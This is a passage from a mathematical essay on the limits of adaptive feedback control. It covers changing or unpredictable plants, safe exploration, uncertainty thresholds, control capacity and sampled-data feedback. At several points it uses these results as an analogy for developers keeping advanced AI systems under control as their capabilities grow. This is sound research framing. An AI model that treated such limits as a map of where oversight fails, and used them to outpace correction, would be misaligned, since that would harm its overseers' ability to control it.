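The total loss is about 3√T, which is 300 after 10,000 steps and 3,000 after a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.03 to 0.003. Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster proved in 2020 that √T is the best possible growth rate when both a and b are unknown, and that a certainty-equivalent controller achieves it by adding random noise that fades in this way.

### Regret on a changing plant

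Now let the hidden parameter move by δ at every step. The controller estimates it from the last N steps, with a test signal of constant variance s². The estimate has variance 1/(s²N) and lags by about δN, so the loss per step is

s² + 1/(s²N) + (δN)²

The best signal has s² = 1/√N, which leaves 2/√N + (δN)². A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second, and their sum is smallest when N = (2δ²)^(−2/5).

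| Movement per step (δ) | Window (N) | Test-signal variance (s²) | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,200 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 190 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

None of these values depends on how long the controller has been running, so neither the loss nor the test signal fades. Slower change reduces the loss, but dividing δ by ten divides the loss by only 2.5.

Yuwei Luo, Varun Gupta and Mladen Kolar proved in 2022 that this scaling is essentially optimal. They measure the plant's change by its total variation V, the sum of all its parameter movements, and their algorithm has regret of order V^(2/5) T^(3/5), up to logarithmic factors. If V grows more slowly than T, the average loss still goes to zero. If variation accumulates at a constant rate δ, then V = δT and regret is of order δ^(2/5) T, which has the same exponent as the rough calculation. Their algorithm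 tests whether the plant has changed instead of using a fixed window, which they argue can be suboptimal even at the best length. When the plant jumps S times and stays constant in between, regret is of order √(ST). Edgar Minasyan and colleagues had shown in 2021 that, under arbitrary disturbances, no algorithm can make the average loss vanish against certain standard classes of controllers unless the plant's variability also grows more slowly than time.

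The bound by Luo and colleagues assumes that a stabilising controller, even a poor one, is always available, so learning only has to improve on it. For a plant that keeps gaining capabilities, finding that controller may be the harder problem. Growth also increases δ. If a parameter grows by 5% per step, δ doubles every 14 steps, and by the rough calculation the loss rises by about a third with each doubling.

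A controller should sometimes experiment only moderately on a changing plant. Keller and Rady (1999) analysed a monopolist who sets prices while the demand curve switches at random between two forms. If the monopolist values future profits enough and the switches are rare, the best policy is to experiment heavily and track demand closely. Otherwise, it is to experiment moderately and track demand poorly. The optimal amount of experimentation jumps at the boundary between these cases, so a slightly faster-changing plant can make it best to give up close tracking.

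### When an experiment can do harm

All of these calculations assume that any harm from a probe is small and recoverable. Suppose instead that a test has probability p of causing damage that adds 1,000 to the control cost, and that, with or without damage, its result lowers the cost by 0.1 per step for as long as it stays valid. If the plant is fixed and runs for 100,000 steps, the test saves up to 10,000 and is worth doing even if damage is certain. If the result expires after 100 steps, the test saves at most 10 and is worth doing only if p is below 1%. The controller must also keep repeating the test. With a test every 100 steps and a risk just under 1% per test, the chance of at least one accident in 10,000 steps is about 63%. If the damage is unlimited, no test with a positive risk is worth doing on average.

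Safe-exploration methods avoid this by ruling out dangerous tests, given enough prior knowledge. SafeOpt, published by Yanan Sui and colleagues in 2015, needs at least one input known to be safe and a limit on how irregularly the safety margin, the distance from a forbidden outcome, can vary with the input. If an input has a margin of 0.5 and the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of input, every input within 0.5 of it is safe. The algorithm tests only inputs that pass such a check, and each result may show that more inputs are safe. Because measurements are noisy, safety is guaranteed only with high probability. SafeOpt cannot reach a better region if an unsafe gap separates it from the starting point.

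The certificates expire as the plant changes. If the margin can fall by 0.01 per step, a measured margin of 0.5 no longer guarantees safety after 50 steps, and the certified range of inputs shrinks by 0.01 on each side at every step. Even the original safe input then needs retesting. A developer relies on the same kind of certificate when testing an AI system with new tools in an environment that safely contained the previous version.

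Waiting also makes the next safe test less informative. Suppose the scalar plant is at x = 0, the noise never exceeds 1, and the state must stay within 2. If b is at most 3, a probe can be as large as 1/3. If b may have grown by 5% per step since the last test, then after 14 steps the controller must allow for a b of about 6 and halve the probe. If b has stayed the same, the test takes four times as many steps to reach the same precision.

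An experiment that does no immediate harm can still leave a plant stuck. In 2012 Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed exploring only where the system can still return to its starting state with high probability. A plant with a(t+1) = a(t) + q u(t)² violates this condition at every probe, because no later input can lower a.

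## How unpredictable can a plant become before no controller can hold it?

In the calculations so far, a measurement of the plant stayed useful for at least a few steps. If the parameters instead take independent random values at every step, past data give no information about the current values, so experiments don't help. Feedback can still hold such a plant if its parameters are not too unpredictable, and control theorists have calculated the exact limit.

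### The uncertainty threshold principle

Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1976), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, found the limit for the scalar plant

x(t+1) = a(t) x(t) + b(t) u(t) + w(t)

in which a(t) and b(t) are new random numbers at every step, independent of all earlier ones. The controller measures x(t) exactly and has the means, variances and covariance of a and b. But it must choose u(t) before it can observe the effect of that step's values.

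Let E stand for the average over the random draws and σ² for the variance of the noise w. For a given state x and input u, the expected square of the next state is

E[a²] x² + 2 E[ab] x u + E[b²] u² + σ²

This is a parabola in u, and its lowest point is at u = −(E[ab]/E[b²]) x. Substituting that input leaves m x² + σ², where

m = var(a) + mean(a)² − (cov(a,b) + mean(a) mean(b))² / (var(b) + mean(b)²)

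No control rule can produce an input that gives a smaller value. Under the best control, the mean square V of the state therefore obeys V(t+1) = m V(t) + σ². If m is below 1, V settles at σ²/(1 − m). If m equals 1, V rises by σ² at every step, and if m is above 1, V grows exponentially. So a controller can keep the mean square bounded only if m is below 1.

*Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Arbitrary Additive and Multiplicative Noise* (2014) notes that the original paper assumed normally distributed parameters. The derivation, however, uses only their means, variances and covariance. *Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs* (2018) repeats the original numerical example with only *a* random, only *b* random, and both random. In each case the computed cost diverges once the variance is too large.

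Suppose first that a is constant and that b has mean 1. Then m = a² var(b)/(1 + var(b)), which is below 1 as long as var(b) is below 1/(a² − 1). The table compares this limit with the one for a certainty-equivalent controller. That controller treats b as equal to its mean, so it applies u = −a x, and the mean square stays bounded only if a² var(b) is below 1.

| a | Largest var(b), best controller | Largest var(b), certainty equivalence |
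|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.76 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.111 |

At a = 1.1, the limit on var(b) is 4.76. If b is normally distributed with that variance, it is negative about a third of the time, so about a third of inputs push the state the wrong way. The best controller handles this by correcting only gently, with a gain of 0.19 where certainty equivalence would use 1.1. This gain follows the same formula as Åström's cautious controller, except that there the variance came from the controller's ignorance and learning could reduce it. A plant with a = 2 leaves little room for caution, because an uncorrected deviation doubles at every step. V also rises steeply near the limit. At a = 2, it settles at 5σ² when var(b) = 0.25 and at 13σ² when var(b) = 0.3.

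Now suppose that b is known exactly and only a is random. The mean of a then drops out, and m = var(a). Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain*, show why in one line. With b = 1,

E[x(t+1)²] = var(a) E[x(t)²] + E[(mean(a) x(t) + u(t))²] + σ²

The input appears only in the middle term. It can make that term zero however large the mean of a is, but it has no effect on the first term, so control fails once var(a) reaches 1. Kostina and colleagues also prove that, below this limit, the controller can work from a fixed number of bits about the state per step instead of an exact measurement. The proof assumes that a and w have finite moments slightly above the fourth, which excludes distributions with very frequent extreme values. An encoder at the plant reports which of a finite number of intervals contains the state. When an unusually large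 a pushes the state out of range, the encoder sends an alarm symbol, and the controller applies no input and widens the range until it contains the state again.

When both parameters vary, m also depends on their covariance. Let a have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and b mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If they vary independently, m is 1.8 and no controller can keep the mean square bounded. With a correlation of 0.5, m drops to 0.95. If a always equals 2b, m is zero, because the gain k = 2 cancels the state at every step even though the controller knows neither value. With a correlation of -1, corrections are weakest when deviations grow fastest, and m rises to 3.2.

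### Optimal but unstable

The threshold mattered to economists too, because they often model future changes in an economy's parameters as random. They also discount the future, so a cost t steps ahead counts αᵗ times as much as the same cost now, with α below 1. In *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977) examined whether discounting changes the threshold.

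Discounting changes the limit for optimality but not the limit for stability. With discounting, an optimal rule for an endless future exists if and only if m is below 1/α, but linear feedback can keep the mean square bounded only if m is below 1. When m lies between 1 and 1/α, there is an optimal policy with a finite cost, but the mean square grows without limit under that policy.

For example, let α = 0.9, a = 2 and mean(b) = 1, with no penalty on inputs. If var(b) is 0.36, m is 1.06. After 100 steps, the expected squared deviation is about 300 times its initial value. The discount factor has by then fallen to 0.000027, so the discounted value is less than 1% of the initial one. Heavier discounting widens the range. With α = 0.5, a policy can be optimal while the mean square nearly doubles at every step.

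Ku and colleagues conclude that a designer who discounts must check stability separately. If the parameters are constant and known, m is zero and the conflict disappears, no matter how large the additive noise is.

### How many bits can an actuator remove?

The threshold principle uses one sense of stability, a bounded mean square. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, generalise it by measuring an actuator, the device that applies the input, in bits. They write the plant as

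x(t+1) = a [x(t) + b(t) u(t)] + w(t)

with a constant and known and b(t) redrawn at every step. Putting a outside the bracket only rescales b.

If a = 2, a deviation doubles at every step, and it takes one more bit to describe it to the same precision. In general, growth adds log₂ a bits per step. Control capacity is the largest number of bits per step that the controller can remove through its unreliable actuator, and it depends only on the distribution of b. For the mean square it is

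C = ½ log₂(1 + mean(b)²/var(b))

A controller can stabilise the plant if the capacity C exceeds log₂ a, but not if C is smaller. With mean(b) = 1 and var(b) = 1/3, the capacity is exactly one bit, so the limit is again a = 2.

Ranade and Sahai derive a similar formula for every power η of the state:

C(η) = max over k of −(1/η) log₂ E[|1 − bk|^η]

A large η penalises rare extreme deviations heavily. As η grows without limit, the condition becomes strictest and requires the state to stay within a fixed bound with certainty. As η approaches zero, it becomes a bound on the average logarithm of the state's size. A constant feedback gain achieves the capacity in each case, and the same gain also works with plant and measurement noise, provided the noise has a finite moment of order η.

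The next table applies these formulas to two actuators. In both, b is uniformly distributed with mean 1.

| What must stay bounded | b between 0 and 2 | b between 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The state itself, with certainty | 0 bits, no growth allowed | 1 bit, a up to 2 |
| The mean square | 1 bit, a up to 2 | 1.85 bits, a up to 3.6 |
| The average logarithm | 1.84 bits, a up to 3.6 | 2.59 bits, a up to 6.0 |

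The differences between the rows are large. With the first actuator, a = 3 and a gain of 0.64, a typical deviation shrinks by about 16% per step, yet the average squared deviation grows 2.4-fold per step, because a few unlucky runs of small b dominate the average. An operator who can tolerate rare large excursions can call this plant controlled, but if a single excursion would be a disaster, the criterion in the top row applies, and it allows no growth at all with this actuator.

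Above the limit in the bottom row, no controller can stabilize the plant in any sense. Ranade and Sahai prove that the probability of the state exceeding any given bound then tends to 1 over time, whatever the controller does. Their proof covers the plant without additive noise and assumes mild conditions on the distribution of b.

The weakest sense can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose an actuator works perfectly half the time and does nothing otherwise. Its capacity is infinite for the average logarithm, because every input that gets through cancels the state completely, but only half a bit for the mean square, which limits *a* to 1.41. If *a* is 10, the controller keeps the state close to the noise level half the time, but on about one step in eight the last three inputs have all failed and the deviation is around 1,000 times the noise.

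#### What side information is worth

A controller can do better if it receives a hint about b(t) before it chooses u(t). It can then use a different gain for each hint, and the capacity for the mean square becomes

C = −½ log₂ E[min over k of E[(1 − bk)² | hint]]

For the actuator with b between 0 and 2, suppose a one-bit hint reveals whether b is in the upper or lower half of the range. The smallest expected square is 1/28 for the upper half and 1/4 for the lower half. Their average is 1/7, so the hint raises the capacity by 0.4 bits, from 1 to 1.40, and the largest a from 2 to 2.65.

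A hint helps more when the sign of b is unknown. If b is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, its mean is zero, and the controller cannot reduce the mean square at all. A one-bit hint that reveals the sign raises the capacity from 0 to 1 bit. In the weaker, logarithmic sense, it raises the capacity from 0.59 to 1.84, a gain of more than one bit from one bit of information. Ranade and Sahai note this effect and attribute it to the value of learning the sign.

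The hint has to arrive in time, because when b is redrawn at every step, knowing its last value exactly doesn't help. In *Stabilizability of Vector Systems with Uniform Actuation Unpredictability*, Arya, Chiu and Ranade (2021) explain that unpredictability harms control more than estimation because a controller must choose an input without knowing the future, while an estimator can revise earlier conclusions as new data come in. They compare lost inputs with lost measurements. In a plant with two directions that grow by factors of 1.5 and 1.4 per step, a controller can keep the mean square bounded only if it loses no more than 23% of its inputs. An estimator tracking the same plant can lose up to 44% of its measurements, because its limit depends only on the faster direction.

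The controller also needs enough information about the state. If it receives the state over a channel with a fixed number of bits per step, that number must exceed log₂ a, even when a and b are constant and known. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves that control requires a minimum rate of information from any sensor, including one whose readings are nonlinear in the state, even with random disturbances.

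### A plant that switches between two hidden values

Independent draws at every step are an extreme case. Real parameters usually persist for a while, so that the last value says something about the next. Lei Guo treats this in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, a survey by Guo, with a plant whose parameters jump among a finite number of settings. The controller never observes the current setting directly. In the simplest case b = 1, and a takes one of two values, A₁ or A₂, switching from one to the other with probability p at each step. A controller can keep the mean square bounded if and only if

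(A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p) < 1

Guo reads the first factor as the complexity of the plant's structure and the second as the uncertainty of the information about it.

The threshold principle explains the formula. Suppose the controller learns after each step which value a had. At the next step, a keeps that value with probability 1 − p and takes the other with probability p, so its variance given this information is (A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p). As before, the mean square then grows unless this variance is below 1. A controller without this information cannot do better, so the condition is necessary.

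The condition is also sufficient because the controller can identify the setting when deviations are large. The next states predicted under the two settings differ by (A₂ − A₁) x. If x is large compared with the noise, a single transition is enough to tell the settings apart, so the long detection delays for small shifts do not matter here. While x is small, the controller may guess wrongly, but this does little harm.

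| Switching probability p | Largest gap between A₁ and A₂ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.05 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.33 |
| 0.99 | 10.05 |

At p = 0.5 the last value of a doesn't help predict the next, so a is again drawn independently at each step. Its two values are equally far from their mean, so var(a) reaches 1 when the gap between them is 2. At p = 0.99 the plant changes at almost every step, but predictably. The controller predicts that a will switch to the other value each time, and it is wrong only once in a hundred steps, as often as at p = 0.01.

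A plant just inside the limit would look well controlled most of the time. Let A₁ = 1.2, A₂ = 11.2 and p = 0.01. While a is 1.2, its expected next value is 1.3, so the controller applies u = −1.3x. In 99 steps out of 100, this leaves a tenth of the deviation. In the other step, a jumps and the deviation becomes 9.9 times as large. The average squared factor is 0.99, and the mean square deviation settles at no less than 100σ². A controller can hold the earlier example's plant, which alternates between 1.2 and 2.5, at any p because the gap is only 1.3.

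Guo's general theorem covers plants with several states, inputs and settings, and replaces the inequality with a set of coupled matrix equations that must have a positive solution. It requires noise that is independent of the jumps and never vanishes, and at least one feedback law under which no two settings produce the same closed-loop behaviour. The scalar plant always has a gain that meets this last condition, because any two different settings behave alike under at most one gain. For example, the weak and strong plants that were indistinguishable at k = 1 differ at every other gain.

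### Surprise per step and total change

These theorems limit how unpredictable the next step may be, but not how far the plant may move over time. Suppose b = 1 and a takes a random walk, changing at each step by a random d(t) with mean zero and variance q. Without noise, the controller can calculate the previous value of a exactly from the last transition and cancel its effect. This leaves x(t+1) = d(t) x(t), so the mean square of x shrinks whenever q is below 1. With q = 0.01, a typically wanders about 10 units from its starting point in 10,000 steps, while the feedback still reduces the mean square of x by 99% at every step.

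Growth becomes dangerous when its unpredictable part increases as the plant grows. Suppose that a rises by an average of 5% per step, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The unpredictable part of a then has a standard deviation of 0.05a, which reaches 1 when a is 20. Starting from 1.2, a takes about 58 steps to get there. If a grew by exactly 5% at every step, a controller that extrapolated the trend would predict a without error, and the limit would never apply.

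For an AI system, the corresponding quantity is the error in the developer's forecast of how the system will behave by the next correction. The doubling time of a time horizon describes the average trend, so it doesn't measure that error. A system that stays close to a fast trend could be easier to control than one that follows a slow trend with sudden leaps.

All of these results assume that the controller knows a great deal about the plant. Athans and colleagues, and Ranade and Sahai, assume that it has the correct distribution of the parameters, and Guo's condition assumes that it has both values of a and the switching probability. These can also change as a plant gains capabilities. If the variance of b was 0.2 in past data and has since risen to 0.4, a plant with a = 2 has moved from m = 0.67 to m = 1.14, but a designer who still uses the old variance will calculate that it is safely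 controllable. Guo's theorem doesn't cover a jump to a third value of a.

The theorems also put no limit on the size of the input. When a is 20, cancelling a deviation takes an input 20 times as large. If a = 2, b = 1 and no input can exceed 10 in magnitude, a state that passes 10 keeps growing even without further disturbance, although both parameters are constant and known. From 11, the largest permitted correction leads to 12 at the next step and 14 at the one after.

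## How much unknown growth can feedback handle, and how often must it act?

The threshold principle assumes the controller has a correct description of the plant's randomness. A separate line of theory studies how much feedback can do when the controller has almost no information about the plant except a limit on how steeply the plant responds to its own state. The plants in these results never change, so old data stay valid and the only difficulty is learning fast enough.

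### A plant with a wholly unknown response

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied the plant

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t)

in which f can be any function and the noise w stays within some unknown bound. The controller may compute its input from all past states by any rule. Its uncertainty about f has a size L, the generalised slope, which is roughly the smallest number for which some constant c satisfies

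|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + c for all x and y

The function f can have jumps and still have a finite L. The linear function f(x) = ax has L = |a|, and every bounded function has L = 0, however rapidly it varies.

With no input, the state stays bounded if L is below 1. At L = 1 it can grow without bound, as it does when f(x) = x + 1. Xie and Guo proved that learning raises the limit to 3/2 + √2, about 2.91, now called the Xie–Guo constant. If L is below this constant, a single feedback law keeps the state bounded for every f in the class. If L is at or above it, every feedback law fails for some f in the class, whatever the starting state.

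The feedback law that succeeds is simple. At each step, the controller finds the earlier state closest to the present one and uses the plant's response there as its estimate of f(x(t)). The error is at most L times the distance between the two states, plus a constant. The controller then picks the input that should bring the next state to the middle of the range visited so far, because the next estimate will be better if that state lies near an old one. Once the nearest old state is very close, the controller aims at its real target instead. The law doesn't require the value of L or the noise bound.

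Let W(t) be the width of the range visited up to time t. If x(t) has just extended the range, its distance from the nearest old state is at most W(t) − W(t−1). Leaving out the constants, the next state then lies at most L[W(t) − W(t−1)] from the middle, while the ends of the range lie W(t)/2 from it. In the worst case, the range therefore grows to

W(t+1) = (L + ½) W(t) − L W(t−1)

This equation has solutions of the form zᵗ if z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0. Here z is real only if (L + ½)² ≥ 4L, which means L is either at least 3/2 + √2 or at most 3/2 − √2, about 0.09. In the second case z is less than 1, so the solutions shrink. Between these two values of L the solutions oscillate, so the equation eventually gives a narrower range. A range of visited states cannot narrow, so it must have stopped growing. The table starts from a first move of size 1.

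| L | Widest range the equation allows | Step at which it stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 42 | 8 |
| 2.8 | 6,700 | 17 |
| 2.9 | 900 billion | 52 |
| 3 | no limit | never |

The guarantee loses practical value well before the limit, since few operators would call a plant controlled if a deviation of 1 could grow to billions.

To show that no other law does better, Xie and Guo imagine an opponent who sets the value of f at each state only after the plant reaches it. Suppose the state lands outside the visited range, at a distance D from the nearest old state. The slope limit allows f to take any value in an interval of length 2LD there. Whatever input the controller applies, one end of that interval puts the next state at least LD from the middle of the range, and the opponent chooses that end. The range then grows at least as fast as the equation predicts. Joining the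 chosen values with straight lines gives a single function with slope at most L. Anyone who knows the feedback law can work out this function in advance, so the controller fails against a plant that was fixed from the start.

The limit rises when the controller knows slightly more. If the value of f at −x follows from its value at x, as it does for odd and even functions, each visit to a state gives information about f at two points. The controller can then aim at zero, and in the worst case the largest distance M from zero obeys M(t+1) = L[M(t) − M(t−1)]. By the same reasoning, the limit becomes L = 4. Longer memory in the plant lowers the limit. Guo reports a theorem that no feedback law works for the whole class once L reaches about 1.80 if the next state depends on the last two states, or about 1.41 if it depends on the last three. He left open whether feedback always succeeds below these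 values.

### Growth of power 4

Giving f a known form changes the problem. Suppose that the power p is known and the coefficient θ is fixed but unknown in

x(t+1) = θ x(t)ᵖ + u(t) + w(t)

In 1997, Guo showed that, with normally distributed noise, feedback can keep this plant stable if and only if p is below 4. Below that limit, a certainty-equivalence controller with least-squares estimates is enough, and its regret grows only logarithmically with time. At p = 4 and above, the state goes to infinity faster than exponentially with positive probability under every feedback law.

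The number comes from a race between learning and growth. If the noise has size 1, a transition from the state x(t−1) determines θ to within about 1/|x(t−1)|ᵖ. The controller cancels the part of the response that it can predict, and the plant multiplies the remaining error by |x(t)|ᵖ. So at worst

log|x(t+1)| ≈ p [log|x(t)| − log|x(t−1)|]

This is the equation for odd and even functions again, with p in place of L and logarithms in place of distances. Li and Guo derive the limit from the corresponding polynomial, z² − pz + p, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Feedback Based on Stochastic Embedding*.

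If the first two states are 1 and 10 and every error is as large as the noise allows, the next states with p = 3 are 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹, 10⁹ and 1. With p = 4, they are 10⁴, 10¹² and 10³². The estimate of θ improves at every step in both cases, but with p = 4 the state grows faster than the estimation error shrinks. Without noise, one transition would reveal θ exactly, and the controller could handle any power.

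More unknown coefficients lower the limit. Suppose that f is a sum of several powers of x, each with its own unknown coefficient. Li, Xie and Guo (2006), in *A polynomial criterion for adaptive stabilizability of discrete-time nonlinear systems*, proved that for bounded noise the answer depends only on the powers. If the powers are nearly equal, their criterion gives these limits:

| Unknown coefficients | Limit on the power |
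|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 1.06 |

Guo concludes that feedback may fail in general for an unknown function that grows faster than linearly, so he and Xie used a slope to measure the uncertainty in a completely unknown f.

An unknown input gain also lowers the limit, from 4 to 3 with one unknown coefficient, as if the plant's power were higher by one. *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, 2026), an October preprint, extends this result from bounded to normally distributed noise and to several powers. Liu's controller starts each stage with a fixed number of growing test pulses, then freezes its estimates and brings the state back down. Each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, so the pulses take up a vanishing share of the time and the average squared state falls to the variance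 of the noise, the lowest value any controller can achieve. If the plant kept changing, the frozen estimates would go out of date during the longer stages.

If the power is also unknown, the limit falls to 3√3/2, or about 2.60, according to *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026), a September preprint that assumes bounded noise. A rough calculation gives the same number. Estimating two unknowns takes two measurements, and the older one limits the accuracy, so log|x(t−2)| replaces log|x(t−1)| in the equation above. The lower limit applies however narrow the range of possible powers is. If the designer knows only that the power lies between 2.99 and 3.01, no single feedback law can stabilise every plant that fits. If the power is known to be exactly 2.99, 3 or 3.01, one law can, because the limit stays at 4 for any finite list. A designer who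 relies on the exact power of an earlier version of a plant therefore loses much of the guaranteed range if growth has shifted that power even slightly.

### Many coupled dimensions

Xie and Guo's plant has a single state. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, extends their theorem to a state with d components, where each component of f may depend on all the others and the controller can push in every direction. This work is also a preprint, from August 2026. It proves that a sharp limit exists for every d and that for large d the limit is approximately

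1 + (log d)/(2d)

The limit is always above 1 and never rises as the dimension d increases. It is at least 1.4 for two dimensions, below 1.141 for 100, and below 1.020 for 1,000. The formula gives 1.023 for 100 dimensions and 1.003 for 1,000, but it leaves out terms that may still matter at these sizes.

Unknown growth is harder to control in higher dimensions, as an unknown rotation shows. Suppose that f rotates the state in an unknown way and stretches it by a factor L. If the state is at distance R from zero and perpendicular to all earlier states, the next response has length LR. The controller can tell from earlier data only that this response will be perpendicular to the earlier ones, so it doesn't know which of the remaining directions to push against. A push in the wrong direction makes the state larger. The state can therefore grow by a factor of L per step as long as untried directions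 remain. In 100 dimensions this can last for dozens of steps, and 30 steps at L = 1.1 multiply the state by about 17. In one dimension, the response can only point left or right, and a single transition shows which.

If f is linear, the controller eventually learns its effect in every direction. But a nonlinear f may behave differently at the larger distances the state has reached by then, so the controller may have to start learning again. Xie and Guo's proof does not carry over to many dimensions because it tracks the width of an interval, and the visited points there do not form one.

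A large plant is not always this hard to control. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) considers a network whose nodes all follow the same unknown function f of one variable. The limit is then the Xie–Guo constant divided by the largest total weight of the links into any node (counting negative weights as positive). If that total is 1, a thousand nodes have the same limit as one, because every node's transitions provide data about f. The controllers must share these data, or at least know their neighbours' data and the largest and smallest states in the network.

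### How often must the controller act?

All these limits depend on the controller acting in discrete steps. In continuous time, adaptive controllers can stabilise many plants that grow faster than linearly, because they can correct a deviation before it has grown much. Most real controllers fall in between, since the plant runs continuously but the controller measures it only every h units of time and holds its input constant until the next measurement. Xue and Guo (2002), in *On Limitations of the Sampled-Data Feedback for Nonparametric Dynamical Systems*, studied this arrangement for the plant

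dx/dt = f(x) + u, with |f(x)| ≤ L|x| + c

where L is now a growth rate. An uncorrected deviation doubles at most once every (log 2)/L units of time, apart from the effect of c. Xue and Guo's theorem, as Guo reports it, is that feedback can stabilise every plant in the class if Lh is below log 4, about 1.39, and that no feedback law can do so if Lh is above 7.53. The first number allows two doublings between actions, and the second corresponds to about eleven.

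A controller without memory is enough for the first part. With c ignored and the state at x₀ > 0, the input −Lx₀ is just strong enough to stop the growth if f pushes outwards as hard as it can. If f pushes towards zero that hard, the input adds to the push and the state overshoots. The state reaches zero after (log 2)/L and, if f keeps pushing in the same direction, it reaches −x₀ after another (log 2)/L. So if the controller acts again before (log 4)/L has passed, a slightly stronger input shrinks the deviation whichever way f pushes.

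The impossibility proof again uses an opponent. Between two measurements the state passes through values that nobody records, so different functions can produce the same measurement. The opponent keeps two such functions, one that has stayed flat and one that has risen steeply by the latest state. If the controller corrects strongly, the opponent picks the flat function and the state shoots past zero. If the controller corrects weakly, the opponent picks the steep one and the state keeps growing.

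Ren and Guo (2005), in *An impossibility theorem on sampled-data feedback of uncertain nonlinear systems*, later narrowed the gap by lowering the upper bound from 7.53 to about 4.757. At that value, their method still yields a plant that grows by at least 58% between actions.

| Lh | Doublings between actions | Can one feedback law stabilise every plant in the class? |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.39 | fewer than 2 | yes |
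| 1.39 to 4.757 | 2 to 6.9 | unknown |
| above 4.757 | more than 6.9 | no |

The lower end has not moved. *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback* (Ren, Cheng and Guo, 2014) still gives log 4 as the guaranteed value, and it is the latest paper on this problem listed in Guo's 2019 lecture slides, *Feedback and Uncertainty*.

Acting more often does not always help. Ren and colleagues recall another result by Xue and Guo, that no sampled controller can globally stabilise plants that grow faster than linearly under unbounded random disturbances, even if it knows f and measures very often. A large enough disturbance can always push the state to a point from which it reaches infinity before the next measurement. For example, if dx/dt = x³, a state of 10 reaches infinity after 0.005 units of time. *High-Probability Sampled-Data Stabilization of General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*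 (2026) gives similar examples and concludes that sampled controllers generally cannot guarantee stability.

### Changing plants and the meaning of L

Li and Guo point out that an impossibility theorem for one class of plants also holds for any class that contains it. Allowing f to change over time enlarges the class, so the limit cannot exceed 2.91. If f could change arbitrarily at every step, subject only to |f(x)| ≤ L|x| + c, past data would be useless and the limit would fall to 1, the same as without any control. For plants that change more slowly, the limit lies between 1 and 2.91. The nearest-neighbour controller would need changes, because it treats old and recent responses as equally reliable.

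These limits describe the worst plant in each class, and most plants are easier to control. With L = 10, feedback fails for some f, but an adaptive controller can stabilise any linear plant f(x) = ax with a fixed a between −10 and 10. For linear plants with several states and no noise, *Robust stabilization of discrete-time linear systems requires nonlinear dynamic feedback* (2026) proves that one nonlinear controller with memory can stabilise every plant in any closed and bounded set, provided that each plant can be stabilised on its own.

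The theorems also assume that growth never stops. If a plant's response eventually levels off, then L = 0 and Xie and Guo's theorem guarantees a bounded state, but the bound may be far larger than an operator can accept.

The two doublings in the sampled-data theorem are doublings of an uncorrected departure, which grows at rate L in a plant that stays the same. METR's time horizons measure how the plant itself changes from one release to the next, so its fastest estimate for their growth, one doubling in 89 days, doesn't imply that developers must correct an AI system at least every six months. A faulty program that copies itself every hour has a doubling time of an hour even if nobody ever improves it, and the guarantee would then require action within two hours. An AI system may also improve quickly while its errors stay where they occur. To apply the theorem, a developer would have to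 measure how fast a departure spreads or worsens when nobody intervenes, which benchmark scores don't show.

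## What happens when the plant gains new parts instead of new parameter values?

Xie and Guo's feedback law works for almost any response f, but it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state, the input and bounded noise. If the plant gains a hidden part, the same state and input can lead to different next states, and refitting the old model can make control worse.

### Refitting a model that lacks a part

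Take again the scalar plant with the hidden state z, which without noise obeys

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + 0.5 u(t) + z(t)

z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) + 0.2 x(t)

Under the old gain of 2.4, deviations grow by 8% per step, as before. An engineer who knows b and refits a finds that a = 1.084 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.28 fits the data, and raises the gain to match. The table shows what happens if the engineer refits each time the deviations settle into a regular pattern.

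| Fit | Estimate of a | Gain k | Factor by which a deviation changes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refitting | 1.20 | 2.40 | 1.08 |
| First refit | 2.28 | 4.57 | −1.18 |
| Second refit | 1.10 | 2.21 | 1.10 |
| Third refit | 2.20 | 4.41 | −1.10 |

From then on the estimate alternates between 2.2 and 1.1, and the plant is unstable with either. Each refit matches the latest data almost perfectly, because z has settled into a fixed ratio to x and the fit counts its effect as part of a.

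The plant itself is easy to control. Eliminating z from the two equations gives

x(t+1) = 2.1 x(t) − 0.88 x(t−1) + 0.5 u(t) − 0.45 u(t−1)

A controller that stores one past state and one past input can apply u(t) = −4.2 x(t) + 1.76 x(t−1) + 0.9 u(t−1), which brings x to zero in one step. The engineer would find this law by fitting four coefficients instead of one.

Leaving an input out of the model does similar damage. Suppose the plant has no hidden state, but someone else's input adds 1 to x at every step. With the correct gain of 2.4, the state rests at 1. A fit without a constant term then estimates a = 2.2, which raises the gain to 4.4. The state then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and every further refit returns 2.2.

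### Rohrs's counterexample

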